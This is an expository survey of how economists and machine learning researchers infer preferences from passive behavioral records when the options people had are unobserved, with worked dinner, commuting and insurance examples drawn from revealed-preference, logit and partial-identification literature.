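# Inferring human values from passive records of behavior when the available options are unknown

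## What an observed act says about a preference, and what passive records leave out

People leave traces of what they do in videos, website and app logs, letters, news reports and books. Such a record is passive when nobody arranged the behavior to learn the person's preferences. Economists have long inferred preferences from behavior, and machine learning researchers now do the same, hoping to give computers a usable description of what people value. Both groups need to know what a person did and what else that person could have done, because an act shows a preference only over some alternative. Passive records usually show what the person did but not the other options they had.

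A person who fasts and a person who starves for lack of food both go without eating, and a camera in either kitchen would film the same thing. The economist Amartya Sen used this pair in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) to argue that choosing to do something when other options are open is different from simply doing it. Sen was writing about well-being, and objected that an economist who looks only at nutrition cannot tell the two people apart. Anyone trying to infer preferences has the same problem. The fast shows that the person ranked something, perhaps a religious duty or a protest, above an available meal. The starving person's empty plate shows nothing about how much that person wants food, and an observer who wrongly believed food was available would conclude that the person did not want to eat.

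### Revealed preference

Economists call the inference from an act to a ranking "revealed preference". Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on observable purchases instead of unobservable utility. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) defines it this way: a consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when another is also affordable reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. The inference depends mostly on the condition that the other bundle was affordable.

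Each data point for the method consists of the options the person was choosing from, called the choice set or menu, and the option they picked. The simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts X as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set that also contains Y. It does not count X as better than Y, because the person may have been indifferent between them.

The method suits consumer spending because an economist can use prices to work out what else the shopper could have bought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes the procedure. The economist first multiplies the purchased quantities by their prices to get the budget, assuming the shopper spends all of it, and lists every bundle that budget would have covered. The economist then ranks the purchased bundle at least as high as every bundle on the list.

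Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 3, and a shopper buys four loaves and two cheeses for 10. One loaf and three cheeses would also have cost 10, so the shopper ranks the bread-heavy basket at least as high. A week later, bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1. The shopper has only 5 to spend and buys one loaf and three cheeses. The bread-heavy basket would now cost 10, so this purchase is consistent with the earlier ranking. Someone who saw only the two baskets, without the prices or the budget, might think the shopper's tastes had changed.

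A ranking takes many such comparisons, and they must be consistent. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that a person who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and rejects X from another menu that contains both. For example, a canteen offers soup, salad and pasta on Monday, and a customer takes soup. On Tuesday the pasta has run out, and the customer takes salad over soup. These choices break the axiom because soup was at least as good as salad on Monday and worse on Tuesday, and no fixed ranking allows both.

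Sen's property alpha requires that the best option in a large set remain best in any smaller set that still contains it. If soup is a customer's best option among soup, salad and pasta, it must also be best when the menu is only soup and salad, or only soup and pasta. The property doesn't determine the best option on a menu of salad and pasta, because choosing soup doesn't show which of those two the customer prefers.

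The weak axiom is somewhat stronger than property alpha because it also restricts how ties can change. Suppose the customer is equally happy to take soup or salad when those are the only dishes. If adding pasta to the menu makes soup the only acceptable dish, property alpha holds but the weak axiom fails. A companion condition, property beta, rules out this case by requiring that if two options tie for best in a set, adding more options leaves either both or neither among the best. Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together.

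The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the theorem that a single preference ranking explains all of a person's choices from every possible menu of a finite set of options if and only if alpha and beta hold. Schenone (2023) points out that when the weak axiom fails, the reason is unclear. The comparisons may not form a proper ranking, or they may form one that does not account for the choices.

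The requirement to observe choices from every possible menu is hard to meet. Ten options already give 165 menus of two or three items, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social scientists do not have the resources to watch people choose from all the relevant sets. With fewer menus, they need a stronger axiom that also rules out contradictory chains of choices, such as soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup. A researcher with only a few complete pairs of menu and choice can still draw a few sound comparisons, but the next section proves that a researcher without the menus cannot draw any.

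Sen again used fasting to question whether property alpha deserves its central place. A person may prefer fasting to a normal meal but have no wish to go hungry when no normal meal is available. If offered a full meal, a meager ration or nothing, this person takes nothing, as a fast. If the full meal is withdrawn, the person may well take the ration. Sen proposed treating "x chosen from S" and "x chosen from T" as two different alternatives, but property alpha then has no content. The example gives a second reason to want the menu of options, because the observer may need it even to describe what the person did.

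### The logit formula and inverse reinforcement learning

Real people do not choose with perfect consistency, and different people want different things. Economists allow for both with a random utility model, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility but utilities vary across people or occasions. The best-known version is the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in 1974. Each option i has a systematic utility Vᵢ plus a random part. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of picking i from a choice set C is

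P(i from C) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ), with the sum running over every option j in C.

The numerator depends only on the option itself, so the choice set affects the probability only through the denominator. Suppose commuters in a town have exponentiated utilities of 6 for driving, 3 for the bus and 1 for walking. A commuter who has all three options drives with probability 6/10, takes the bus with probability 3/10 and walks with probability 1/10. For a commuter with the same tastes but no car, the denominator falls from 10 to 4, which raises the probability of taking the bus from 3/10 to 3/4 and of walking from 1/10 to 1/4.

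Inverse reinforcement learning is the counterpart in machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores situations or courses of action, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a high score. In the inverse problem, the researcher infers the reward function from behavior. The researcher specifies a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The data are pairs of a state and the action taken there. In the Bayesian form, the researcher starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken each recorded action.

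Researchers usually allow for the person's mistakes by making better actions more likely but not certain. They commonly use the softmax rule, which is the logit formula with the long-run reward of an action in place of utility and the action set A in place of the menu. The researcher chooses the actions in A beforehand, so the algorithm does not infer what the person could have done.

### Three sets of options

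"What the person could have done" can mean several things, as a laptop purchase shows. A store's website lists forty laptops. These form the feasible set, which contains every option that exists in the situation, whether or not this customer can take it or has noticed it. Twenty-five cost more than the customer can pay and three others are out of stock, which leaves twelve. If the customer weighs all twelve, they are the choice set. More likely, the customer scrolls through the first results and compares three. Economists call those three a consideration set, a choice set narrowed by what the person noticed or thought about. The purchase then shows that the customer ranks one laptop at least as high as two others. An analyst who assumed the customer had chosen from the whole website would infer thirty-nine comparisons, thirty-seven of which the customer never made.

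*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons why a researcher may not have the choice set. The set may be recorded somewhere but missing from the data, as when a study of college enrollment lacks the list of colleges that admitted each student. In other cases the set is a mental construct. A researcher can be sure that a computer buyer did not know of every computer on the market, but cannot observe which ones the buyer knew of. Stock levels and prices can be recovered, at least in principle, but there is much weaker evidence of what a person paid attention to. According to the paper, researchers most commonly assume, often without stating it, that everyone chose from the whole feasible set or from some known part of it.

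### What the records contain

Researchers use passive records, even though the menus of available options are hard to find, because such records are plentiful. In a 2017 essay, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans compared inverse reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which people must label examples one by one for each task. A method that learns from behavior can in principle use any record of it. They pointed to trillions of data points in Facebook's logs, and to YouTube videos, history books and literature, which cover imagined situations as well as real ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have also proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values.

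The records differ a good deal in what they hold.

| Record | Situation | Act | Options | Person's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | In part: what the camera faced, often with jumps in time | Visible but unlabeled; small movements are easy to miss | Only objects in view, with no sign of which ones the person could use | Rarely, unless the person speaks |
| Platform logs | The page on the screen, if the company stores it | Exact: clicks and scrolling | Items on the page, but not which ones the person noticed, nor anything offline | No |
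| Location traces | Place and time | Movement; the activity at each stop is a guess | No: a trace does not show whether a bus was running that day | No |
| Text | Whatever the writer described | In the writer's words and interpretation | Sometimes, when the writer mentions a rejected course | Sometimes, as the writer's account of them |

The record of the act itself is also less reliable than it looks. Inverse reinforcement learning requires states and actions as separate, labeled entries. Steinhardt and Evans accept that these are available when an expert parks a car, because sensors record the steering and braking and a simulator provides the transition function. But with a film of two pilots in a cockpit, someone has to infer the actions, which may include nudging a control or nodding to a colleague. If an attacker strikes one of the pilots and the pilot hits back by reflex, whoever builds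 the action classifier must decide whether the blow counts as an act that reflects the pilot's values. The learning algorithm cannot check that decision because it has no data on the mental process behind the blow. Better recognition software would catch more of the nods and nudges, but the record would still not show what options the pilots had.

Platform logs come closest to recording both the options a person had and the one they chose, which is why Steinhardt and Evans thought them more promising than video or books. But they also recognized that much of life happens offline. A log may show a student reading course notes most evenings without any record of the exam, or of the internship the student hoped to win with a good grade, so the reading looks like a pastime.

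### Wrong beliefs about what a person could do

Steinhardt and Evans were mainly concerned with what happens when the researcher's model of the person is wrong. In some of their cases, the model is wrong about what the person knows. For example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew this will infer that they like walking, when they wanted a drink and thought they could get one there. People choose among the options they think they have, so even a complete list of the real options can mislead.

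Inferring a preference requires knowing the available options, but other errors can arise even when the options are known and simple. In a simulation, Steinhardt and Evans gave a fictional Alice nine days to finish a tedious task. Each day Alice could work or wait, and she waited until the last day. One model assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to Alice than the effort. When Alice did finish, the model explained the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its initial value. A second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate effort, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

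Steinhardt and Evans's warning about a person's abilities bears most directly on passive records. If a researcher wrongly believes that someone can take an action, they wrote, the researcher may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. The commuters from the logit example show that this error can reverse the inferred order of preferences. If half of them have no car and everyone's tastes are the same as before, 30 percent of the town drives, 52.5 percent takes the bus and 17.5 percent walks. An analyst who has only these shares and assumes that everyone could drive will conclude that the town likes the bus 1.75 times as much as driving, measured in exponentiated utilities. By the same measure, the commuters actually like driving twice as much as the bus.

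The analyst could not detect the error from the data, because the mistaken model reproduces all three shares exactly. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar error with a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the daily behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. Such errors become visible when circumstances change. If every commuter had a car, the analyst's model would still predict that 30 percent drive, but the true figure would be 60 percent.

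## Why choices alone do not determine preferences

Suppose footage of a thousand people, each eating one dinner, shows 70 percent eating soup and 30 percent eating steak, but not what else was in their kitchens. Perhaps everyone had both dishes to choose from, and 70 percent prefer soup. Perhaps each person had only the dish they ate, in which case any percentage of them could prefer soup. Or perhaps everyone prefers steak and only 30 percent could get it. The footage fits all three accounts, but if every kitchen later had both dishes, 70 percent of diners would eat soup under the first account and nobody would under the last.

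A little algebra shows how much freedom there is. Let q be the share of diners who prefer soup, and ignore ties. A soup lover eats steak only when there is no soup, which happens with probability s. A steak lover eats soup only when there is no steak, which happens with probability r. Then

share eating soup = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)r.

We can estimate the left side of the equation, 0.7, from the footage, but s, r and q on the right are all unknown. If s is 0.3 and r is 0.7, the right side equals 0.7 for any value of q. Filming a million dinners would give us a more precise estimate of the left side, but it wouldn't narrow the range of possible values for q.

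The argument extends to any number of dishes. Any record of who ate what is consistent with any rankings of the dishes, because each person's menu may have held only the dish they ate, making it the best one available. Watching the same person on many evenings does not help, because the menu may have changed every evening. A researcher who knows nothing about the menus therefore cannot infer which of any two dishes a diner prefers.

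Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The share q is not identified here, but some knowledge of the menus can make it partially identified, meaning that unlimited data would confine it to a range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how researchers work with such ranges. They start with every value compatible with the data alone, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range. The paper also quotes a 1950 warning by the economists Koopmans and Reiersol against choosing a model's assumptions because they produce a single answer.

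### A general equation for choices and menus

Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, write the problem for any finite number of options:

λ(a) = Σ_d Σ_A Q(d) · π_d(A) · 1[d(A) = a]

- λ(a) is the share of people who chose option a. A passive record usually supplies only this.
- A is a menu.
- d is a decision rule, which specifies what a person would pick from each menu, and d(A) is the pick from menu A. The rule may follow a ranking, but it need not, so the equation also covers habits and mistakes.
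- Q(d) is the share of people who follow rule d. The researcher wants to find this.
- π_d(A) is the probability that a person with rule d faces menu A. It carries the subscript d because menus may depend on tastes, as when steak lovers keep steak in the freezer.
- The last term equals 1 if rule d picks a from menu A, and 0 otherwise. The double sum therefore adds up only those combinations of rule and menu that end in a.

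In the standard analysis, the researcher sees each menu, so π_d puts all its probability on one menu. In the dinner example there are two rules, "prefer soup" and "prefer steak", and the equation reduces to the one with q, s and r.

Now suppose the researcher knows nothing about π_d. A person with rule d could have picked anything that d selects from at least one possible menu. Epstein and Patel prove that a distribution of rules then fits the data if and only if, for every group of options K, the share of people who chose something in K is at least the share whose rule never selects anything outside K. If every one-item menu is possible, each rule selects every option from some menu. No rule is then limited to a smaller group of options, so every distribution of rules fits the data.

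The same ignorance makes the model almost impossible to refute. Whatever the choice shares are, some distribution of rules will fit them, provided that somebody could have picked each chosen option.

Even one fact about the menus can rule out some possible preferences. Epstein and Patel give an example with three abstract options, recast here as dinners. Some kitchens had only soup, some had soup and steak, and some had soup, steak and pie. Half the diners ate soup, a quarter ate steak and a quarter ate pie. Half the diners could like steak best, a quarter soup and a quarter pie, if half of the steak lovers had only soup and all the pie lovers had pie available. But if the researcher learns that every kitchen had steak, those preferences are ruled out, because all the steak lovers would have eaten steak and only a quarter of the diners did.

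### Partial knowledge of the menus

Researchers often know something about the menus without knowing exactly who had what. Epstein and Patel represent this with a method from robust statistics called ε-contamination. The researcher makes a best guess about the menus, π̂_d, and allows a fraction ε of the probability to follow some other distribution, π̃_d, about which the researcher assumes nothing:

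π_d = (1 − ε) · π̂_d + ε · π̃_d

The 2024 version of the paper applied this formula to the choices that menus lead to. A later version with the same title (Epstein and Patel, 2026) applies it directly to the menus. An ε of 0 means full confidence in the guess, and an ε of 1 means complete ignorance.

Suppose the best guess about the original dinners is that everyone had both soup and steak available. Then at least a fraction 1 − ε of the soup lovers must have eaten soup, and at least the same fraction of the steak lovers must have eaten steak. Since 70 percent of diners ate soup and 30 percent ate steak, the share of soup lovers, q, can be at most 0.7/(1 − ε), and the share of steak lovers, 1 − q, can be at most 0.3/(1 − ε).

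| ε | Share of diners who may prefer soup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 67% to 78% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 57% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% to 100% |
| 0.7 or more | 0% to 100% |

The conclusion that most diners prefer soup holds as long as ε is below 0.4.

The researcher chooses ε because the data do not determine it, and a small ε narrows the range whether or not the researcher has good evidence about the kitchens. It is probably safer to report how large ε can be before a conclusion fails, and then ask whether anything known about the kitchens justifies a smaller value.

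Another common assumption is that menus do not depend on tastes. Epstein and Patel give another example, which shows how much conclusions about preferences can depend on this assumption. Suppose every diner likes steak best, and diners differ only in whether soup or pie comes second. Every kitchen has at least two of the three dishes, and a third of the diners eat each dish. Anyone who ate soup or pie must not have had steak available.

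If both types of diner were equally likely to be without steak, the equal shares of soup and pie mean that half the diners put soup second and half put pie second. Without that assumption, the choice shares fit equally well if anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of the diners put soup second. For example, two-thirds could put soup second if half of them, and everyone who puts pie second, had no steak available.

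### A minimum number of options

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that every person chose from at least k of the n feasible options. The menus can arise in any way and depend on tastes in any way. The chosen option must then be among that person's n − k + 1 best. If n − k + 1 or more options ranked above it, all of them would have been missing from the menu, leaving at most k − 1 options, which is below the minimum.

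Suppose each person chose from at least k of n possible options. If k equals n, everyone had the full menu, so the chosen option is the person's favorite. If k is 1, the choice doesn't narrow down the person's preferences, because the chosen option may have been the only one available. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore require k to be at least 2.

Take three dishes, with at least two on every menu. Of the diners, 60 percent chose soup, 30 percent steak and 10 percent pie. Each person picked one of their two best dishes, so nobody picked the dish they rank last. The share ranking a dish last can therefore be at most one minus its choice share:

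| Dish | Share choosing it | Share that may rank it last | Share that may rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 60% | 0% to 40% | 0% to 100% |
| Steak | 30% | 0% to 70% | 0% to 100% |
| Pie | 10% | 0% to 90% | 0% to 100% |

Everyone could like pie best, as the last column shows, even though diners chose soup six times as often. In that case, the 90 percent who didn't eat pie weren't offered it and chose between soup and steak. The 60 percent who ate soup rank it second, and the 30 percent who ate steak rank steak second. It's also possible that nobody likes pie best, because the 10 percent who ate it may not have been offered their favorite. The data show that at least 60 percent of diners rank soup above one of the other two dishes, but not which one.

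Not everyone has to have at least two dishes available. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the data still provide some information about preferences if the researcher can put a limit below 100 percent on each person's chance of having only one option. With a limit of 20 percent, the largest share of people who could rank soup last rises from 40 to 50 percent. With a limit of 60 percent, it rises to 100 percent, so the bound on soup rules nothing out.

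### Car insurance deductibles

These bounds are wide partly because the diners may rank the dishes in any order. A theory of how people value the options can narrow the bounds by ruling out many of these orders. Barseghyan and colleagues used such a theory to study the deductibles that American households chose for car collision insurance. The deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself, and a higher deductible makes the policy cheaper.

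An insurance company supplied records of households that first bought this cover between 1998 and 2007, and the final sample contained 111,890 households. The feasible set had five deductibles. About 65 percent of households chose $500, 15.2 percent chose $200, 13.7 percent chose $250, 4.6 percent chose $1,000 and 1.1 percent chose $100. The researchers could calculate each household's premium for every deductible, and they used the company's claims data to estimate its chance of making a claim. They did not know which deductibles a sales agent had quoted, or which ones a household had dismissed because it could not afford the premium or the repair bill.

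They assumed that households weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, and that households differ in how much they dislike risk. They also assumed that every household chose from at least three of the five deductibles, the highest minimum consistent with the data.

The choices of at least 76 percent of households can be explained only if some deductibles were missing from their menus, and those of at least 11 percent only if two were missing. These figures also assume that the number of options a household had was unrelated to its attitude to risk.

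Much of this result comes from the $200 deductible, which almost no household should have wanted. The company gave the same discount for moving from $100 to $200 as for moving from $200 to $250. Consider a household that cares only about average cost and has an 8.8 percent chance of a claim, the average in the sample. Moving from $100 to $200 adds $8.80 a year to its expected repair bills, and moving from $200 to $250 adds another $4.40. The household should therefore prefer $250 to $200 if the discount is at least $8.80, and $100 to $200 if the discount is smaller. Similar reasoning applies to households with a reasonable degree of risk aversion.

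More households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. Standard models, including the logit, cannot produce that pattern if they assume that every household considered every option. Models that allow households to consider only some of the options can, because $200 may be the best choice for a household that never considered $100 or $250.

Not knowing the menus also limits what the data show about attitudes to risk. Barseghyan and colleagues expressed average risk aversion as the amount above the expected loss of $100 that a household would pay to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from $62 to $307. They also fitted two models that specify how menus form. One, in which all menus of a given size are equally likely, gave an interval of $115 to $117. The other, in which each deductible has its own chance of entering the menu, gave $211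 to $216. These narrow intervals do not overlap, so at least one gets its precision from a wrong assumption. They could reject the model with equally likely menus because its estimates fell outside the range that the data allow.

The 76 percent figure also depends on the theory of choice. Independent random errors do not explain the popularity of the $200 deductible, but a systematic attraction to it might, even in households that could choose from all five deductibles. In the general equation, this would be a different decision rule d combined with a full menu. The insurance data alone cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which households considered only some of the deductibles. The 2026 version of Epstein and Patel's paper notes that rules and menus are mathematically interchangeable, so the same method can bound the distribution of menus when the rules are poorly known.

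### Separate records of menus and choices

Sometimes a researcher knows how common each menu was and how common each choice was, but not which choice came from which menu. *Marginal stochastic choice* (Azrieli and Rehbeck, 2025) uses groceries as an example. Sales data show how often shoppers buy each product, and researchers have used U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics data to calculate how often products are out of stock. It is much harder to reconstruct which products were on the shelf when a particular shopper made a choice, partly because an item in the store's inventory may not be on the shelf.

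The frequencies of choices and of available options must satisfy one condition. For any group of options, the share of choices from that group must be at least the share of occasions when only options in that group were available. For example, if half of all kitchens have only soup, at least half of all dinners must be soup.

With two options, this kind of data helps a good deal. In the original dinner example, a separate survey might find that 50 percent of kitchens had only soup, 10 percent had only steak and 40 percent had both. Soup-only kitchens would then account for 50 of the 70 percentage points of soup. The other 20 must come from kitchens with both dishes, so half of the people who had a choice took soup. The tastes of the 60 percent who had no choice are unknown, so the share preferring soup is between 20 and 80 percent. If menus are unrelated to tastes, the share is 50 percent,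 well below the 70 percent in the footage.

Even when records match every choice to its menu, inferring preferences from them requires an assumption about how menus relate to tastes. Wang (2026) proves in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that if menus may depend on tastes, people with stable rankings of the options can produce any pattern of choices.

With three or more options, the separate frequencies of menus and choices usually fit more than one distribution of preferences, even if menus are unrelated to tastes. In an example adapted from Azrieli and Rehbeck, the options are soup, steak and pie. A quarter of the menus contain all three dishes, and each of the three possible pairs makes up another quarter. People choose each dish a third of the time. These frequencies fit a population split equally among the rankings soup–steak–pie, steak–pie–soup and pie–soup–steak,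 in which two-thirds of people prefer soup to steak. They fit equally well if the population is split equally among the other three possible rankings, in which case only one-third prefer soup to steak.

The frequencies do limit how many people can rank soup first. Those people eat soup whenever it is available, which is on three-quarters of occasions. If they made up more than four-ninths of the population, their soup dinners alone would exceed the recorded third of all dinners.

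Azrieli and Rehbeck also find that such data cannot test whether people have stable rankings at all. Any menu and choice frequencies that satisfy the availability condition could come from a random utility model. The logit formula, which economists also call the Luce model, is much more restrictive but also fits almost any such data, so a close fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Unlike the general model, it usually gives one set of preferences instead of a range, because its option weights are unique unless the options fall into separate groups that never share a menu.

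## Estimating preferences and hidden choice sets together

To get a single estimate of what people prefer, instead of a range, researchers have to describe how people come to have their options. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski split each choice into two stages. A person first ends up with a choice set and then picks from it. The probability of observing a choice of option i is

P(i) = Σ Q(C) · P(i from C), with the sum running over every choice set C that contains i.

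Q(C) is the probability that the person's choice set is C. The second factor is often the logit formula.

In the commuting example, where half the town has a car, the formula gives the share of bus riders as ½ · 3/10 + ½ · 3/4, or 52.5 percent. Such shares alone are not enough to separate tastes from choice sets, so the methods below also use other data, such as price changes or repeated choices by the same person, and make further assumptions.

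The formula also grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty choice sets. Each option appears in 512 of them, so its choice probability is a sum of 512 terms. The researcher has 1,022 unknown set probabilities (the last follows because they add up to one) but only nine independent choice shares to estimate them from. Twenty options give more than a million possible sets, and a hundred give more than 10³⁰.

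### Modeling how the sets form

In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) sort the methods into two families. Methods in the larger family "integrate over" the choice sets, meaning they keep Manski's sum and add a model of Q.

An influential example is Michelle Goeree's 2008 study of the US market for personal computers, which had more than 2,100 products. Goeree assumed that a buyer notices each computer independently of the others. The probability of a choice set is then the chance of noticing every computer in it, multiplied by the chance of missing every computer outside it. A second logit formula relates the chance of noticing a computer to observed characteristics, such as advertising, so Goeree had to estimate only a handful of coefficients instead of a separate probability for every possible set. Summing over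 all the sets would still have taken too long, so Goeree averaged over a random sample of them.

This approach estimates both what people want and which options they are likely to have. A researcher can then predict what people would choose if they had other options, for example after a reform that lets patients see more specialists.

The results depend on the model of Q. Goeree assumes that shoppers notice each product independently, but shoppers who walk down an aisle notice everything in it together. A logit formula never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the model gives some probability to sets that some people could not have had. Crawford and colleagues point out that the estimates can then settle on wrong values however much data there is. Most applications also assume that choice sets are unrelated to the tastes the researcher cannot observe, which excludes cases such as steak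 lovers being more likely to have steak in the freezer.

Ignoring differences in people's options can be worse. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from at most five options, then fitted a logit model as if everyone had all five. When 10 percent of the people lacked one option, the model underestimated the effect of the options' measured attribute by 11 percent. The underestimate was 36 percent when half the people lacked one option, and 57 percent when 30 percent of the people had only two options.

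### Using past choices as a substitute for the set

Methods in the other family "difference out" the choice sets, so they need no model of Q. They work because, under the logit formula, people in the commuting example take the bus three times as often as they walk, whether or not they have a car. A researcher who is sure that both the bus and walking were available to someone can therefore compare those two and ignore any other options. Daniel McFadden proposed this in 1978 for housing choices, where the researcher knows the options but there are too many to compute with.

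When the options are unknown, a person's own past choices show some of them. If someone ate soup on Monday and steak on Tuesday, and the kitchen's contents did not change, both dishes were available on both days. Crawford and colleagues call a set built this way a sufficient set. They originally wrote that a logit fitted to any such subset of the true options would give correct estimates in large samples.

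Suppose 64 diners can choose between soup and one other dish on each of three nights, and each picks soup with probability 3/4 every night. On average, 27 eat soup three times, 27 eat it twice, 9 eat it once and 1 never does. The researcher does not know the menus, so she excludes the 28 diners who ate only one dish, because they may have had no alternative. The other 36 ate both dishes, so they evidently had a choice. Of their 108 dinners, 63 were soup, so the researcher would conclude that diners with a choice eat soup 58 percent of the time, when the true figure is 75 percent.

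The error comes from the way the researcher selected the diners. A diner who has eaten soup twice enters the sample only by eating steak on the third night, so for that diner the third dinner was bound to be steak. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that McFadden's theorem has a correction for this, which the survey had left out:

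P(i from D) = exp(Vᵢ + ln π(D|i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln π(D|j)), with the sum running over every option j in D.

D is the reduced set, and π(D|i) is the probability that the researcher would have ended up with D if the person had chosen i. The correction cancels only if this probability is the same for every option in D. This is true when the researcher draws the extra options at random with equal chances, but generally not when D comes from the person's own choices.

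Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and changed their definition. The researcher may now compare a person's sequence of choices only with sequences that would have led to the same sufficient set. For a diner who ate soup, steak and steak, these are the six sequences that contain both dishes. Three soups or three steaks no longer count. In the example, 27 diners ate soup twice and steak once, and 9 did the reverse, which gives the correct odds of three to one. Adding diners who ate only one dish would not change this ratio.

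A second corrected version suits choice sets that grow over time, as when shoppers gradually discover products. It uses only the occasions when a person chose something they had chosen before, and compares that choice with everything else they had chosen up to then. For the diner who ate soup, steak and then steak again, it uses only the third dinner.

Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, keeps the simpler method and works out when the correction becomes negligible. This requires many past choices, across which the person's tastes, the choice set and the attributes of the options all stay the same. Guevara proves that under these conditions the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of people and past choices grow.

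The same paper tests the method on 1,000 simulated people who each consider 10 of 100 options. Guevara measured the error in the ratio of two coefficients, which shows how people trade one attribute against another.

| Options the researcher assumes | Error if attributes stay fixed | Error if attributes vary |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 32% | 32% |
| Latest choice and 5 earlier ones | 4.6% | −13% |
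| Latest choice and 10 earlier ones | 1.8% | −8.8% |
| Latest choice and 20 earlier ones | 0.78% | −4.8% |
| Latest choice and 40 earlier ones | 0.77% | −1.0% |

With fixed attributes, none of the errors for past choices is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the coefficients themselves are estimated less accurately than their ratio. With five earlier choices, one averaged 0.185 when its true value was 0.5. With varying attributes, the error shrinks mainly because 40 earlier choices reveal nearly the whole set. By then, three-quarters of the simulated people had chosen each of their ten options at least once.

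Crawford and colleagues applied their corrected method to chocolate bars bought for immediate consumption by 532 British women between 2009 and 2014. More than 100 products were on the market at any time. When they assumed that each woman considered every bar sold in that type of shop, a typical increase in exposure to a brand's advertising appeared to raise the value of a bar by 52.5 pence, close to the average price of 58 pence. When they instead built the choice sets from the previous 12 months of purchases, the estimate fell to 25.9 pence. One plausible reason is that advertising makes people notice a bar as well as want it, and the first estimate includes both effects.

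Differencing out does not show how common each choice set is, so it gives only bounds on what people would choose in new circumstances. It also discards everyone who always picks the same thing, including the 27 diners in the dinner example who ate soup every night. People with the strongest preferences are the most likely never to vary their choice, and the method cannot tell them from people who had no other option.

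### Asymmetric responses to price changes

*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017) shows that price changes can be enough to estimate Manski's formula, even if prices affect both attention and preference. Researchers had thought that estimating it required either direct data on what people considered or a variable that affects choice sets but not tastes.

Suppose customers can choose between two insurance plans, a default that they keep if they do nothing and a rival. If everyone compares both plans, only the difference in price matters, so raising the default's price by $10 moves as many customers to the rival as raising the rival's price by $10 moves to the default. Now suppose some customers look at the rival only when the default becomes expensive. Raising the default's price then also makes more customers look at the rival, while raising the rival's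 price doesn't change how many look.

Let x₀ and x₁ be the prices of the default and the rival, s₀ and s₁ their market shares, and μ the probability that a customer considers both. If s₁* is the rival's share among customers who consider both, then s₁ = μ · s₁*. The responses among those customers are symmetric and cancel, which leaves

∂ ln μ/∂x₀ = (1/s₁) · (∂s₁/∂x₀ − ∂s₀/∂x₁).

Suppose the rival has 20 percent of the market. A $10 increase in the default's price moves 3 percent of all customers to the rival, and a $10 increase in the rival's price moves 1 percent to the default. Dividing the 2-point difference by the rival's 20 percent share gives 10 percent, which is roughly how much the increase in the default's price raised the number of customers who compare plans.

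The formula gives changes in attention, so estimating the level of attention requires another assumption. Abaluck and Adams assume that everyone would look at the other options if the default's price were extreme enough, and they add up the changes in attention between the current price and that one. With more than two options, they assume that the default alone determines whether people look at all the others, that each option has its own chance of being noticed, or a combination of the two.

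The method also requires a price, or some other attribute, that matters equally whichever option it belongs to. Changes in this attribute must affect which options customers consider, and must be unrelated to anything about the options that customers can see but the researcher can't. If half the customers never look at the rival, whatever the default costs, both responses shrink by half and remain equal, so symmetric responses do not prove that every customer considered every option. Asymmetry may also have causes other than inattention, such as income effects or a tendency to react to percentage changes. Abaluck and Adams argue that comparing options at the same price deals with many of these cases.

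The researchers used a laboratory experiment, where they knew the true choice sets, to test the version of the model in which each option has its own chance of being noticed. Participants made a series of choices, each from a menu with only some of ten possible goods. The researchers then estimated the model using the choices but not the menus. It accurately recovered how often each good had been available, and its estimates of preferences matched those from an analysis that used the menus.

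They also compared cross-price elasticities, which measure how much demand for one good changes when another good's price rises by 1 percent. Conventional models with about as many parameters had an average error 2.5 times larger, and the difference between the errors was 45.5 percent of the average elasticity. This is good evidence that the method can recover hidden menus, but weaker evidence about attention outside the laboratory, because the experiment limited what participants could choose rather than relying on what they noticed.

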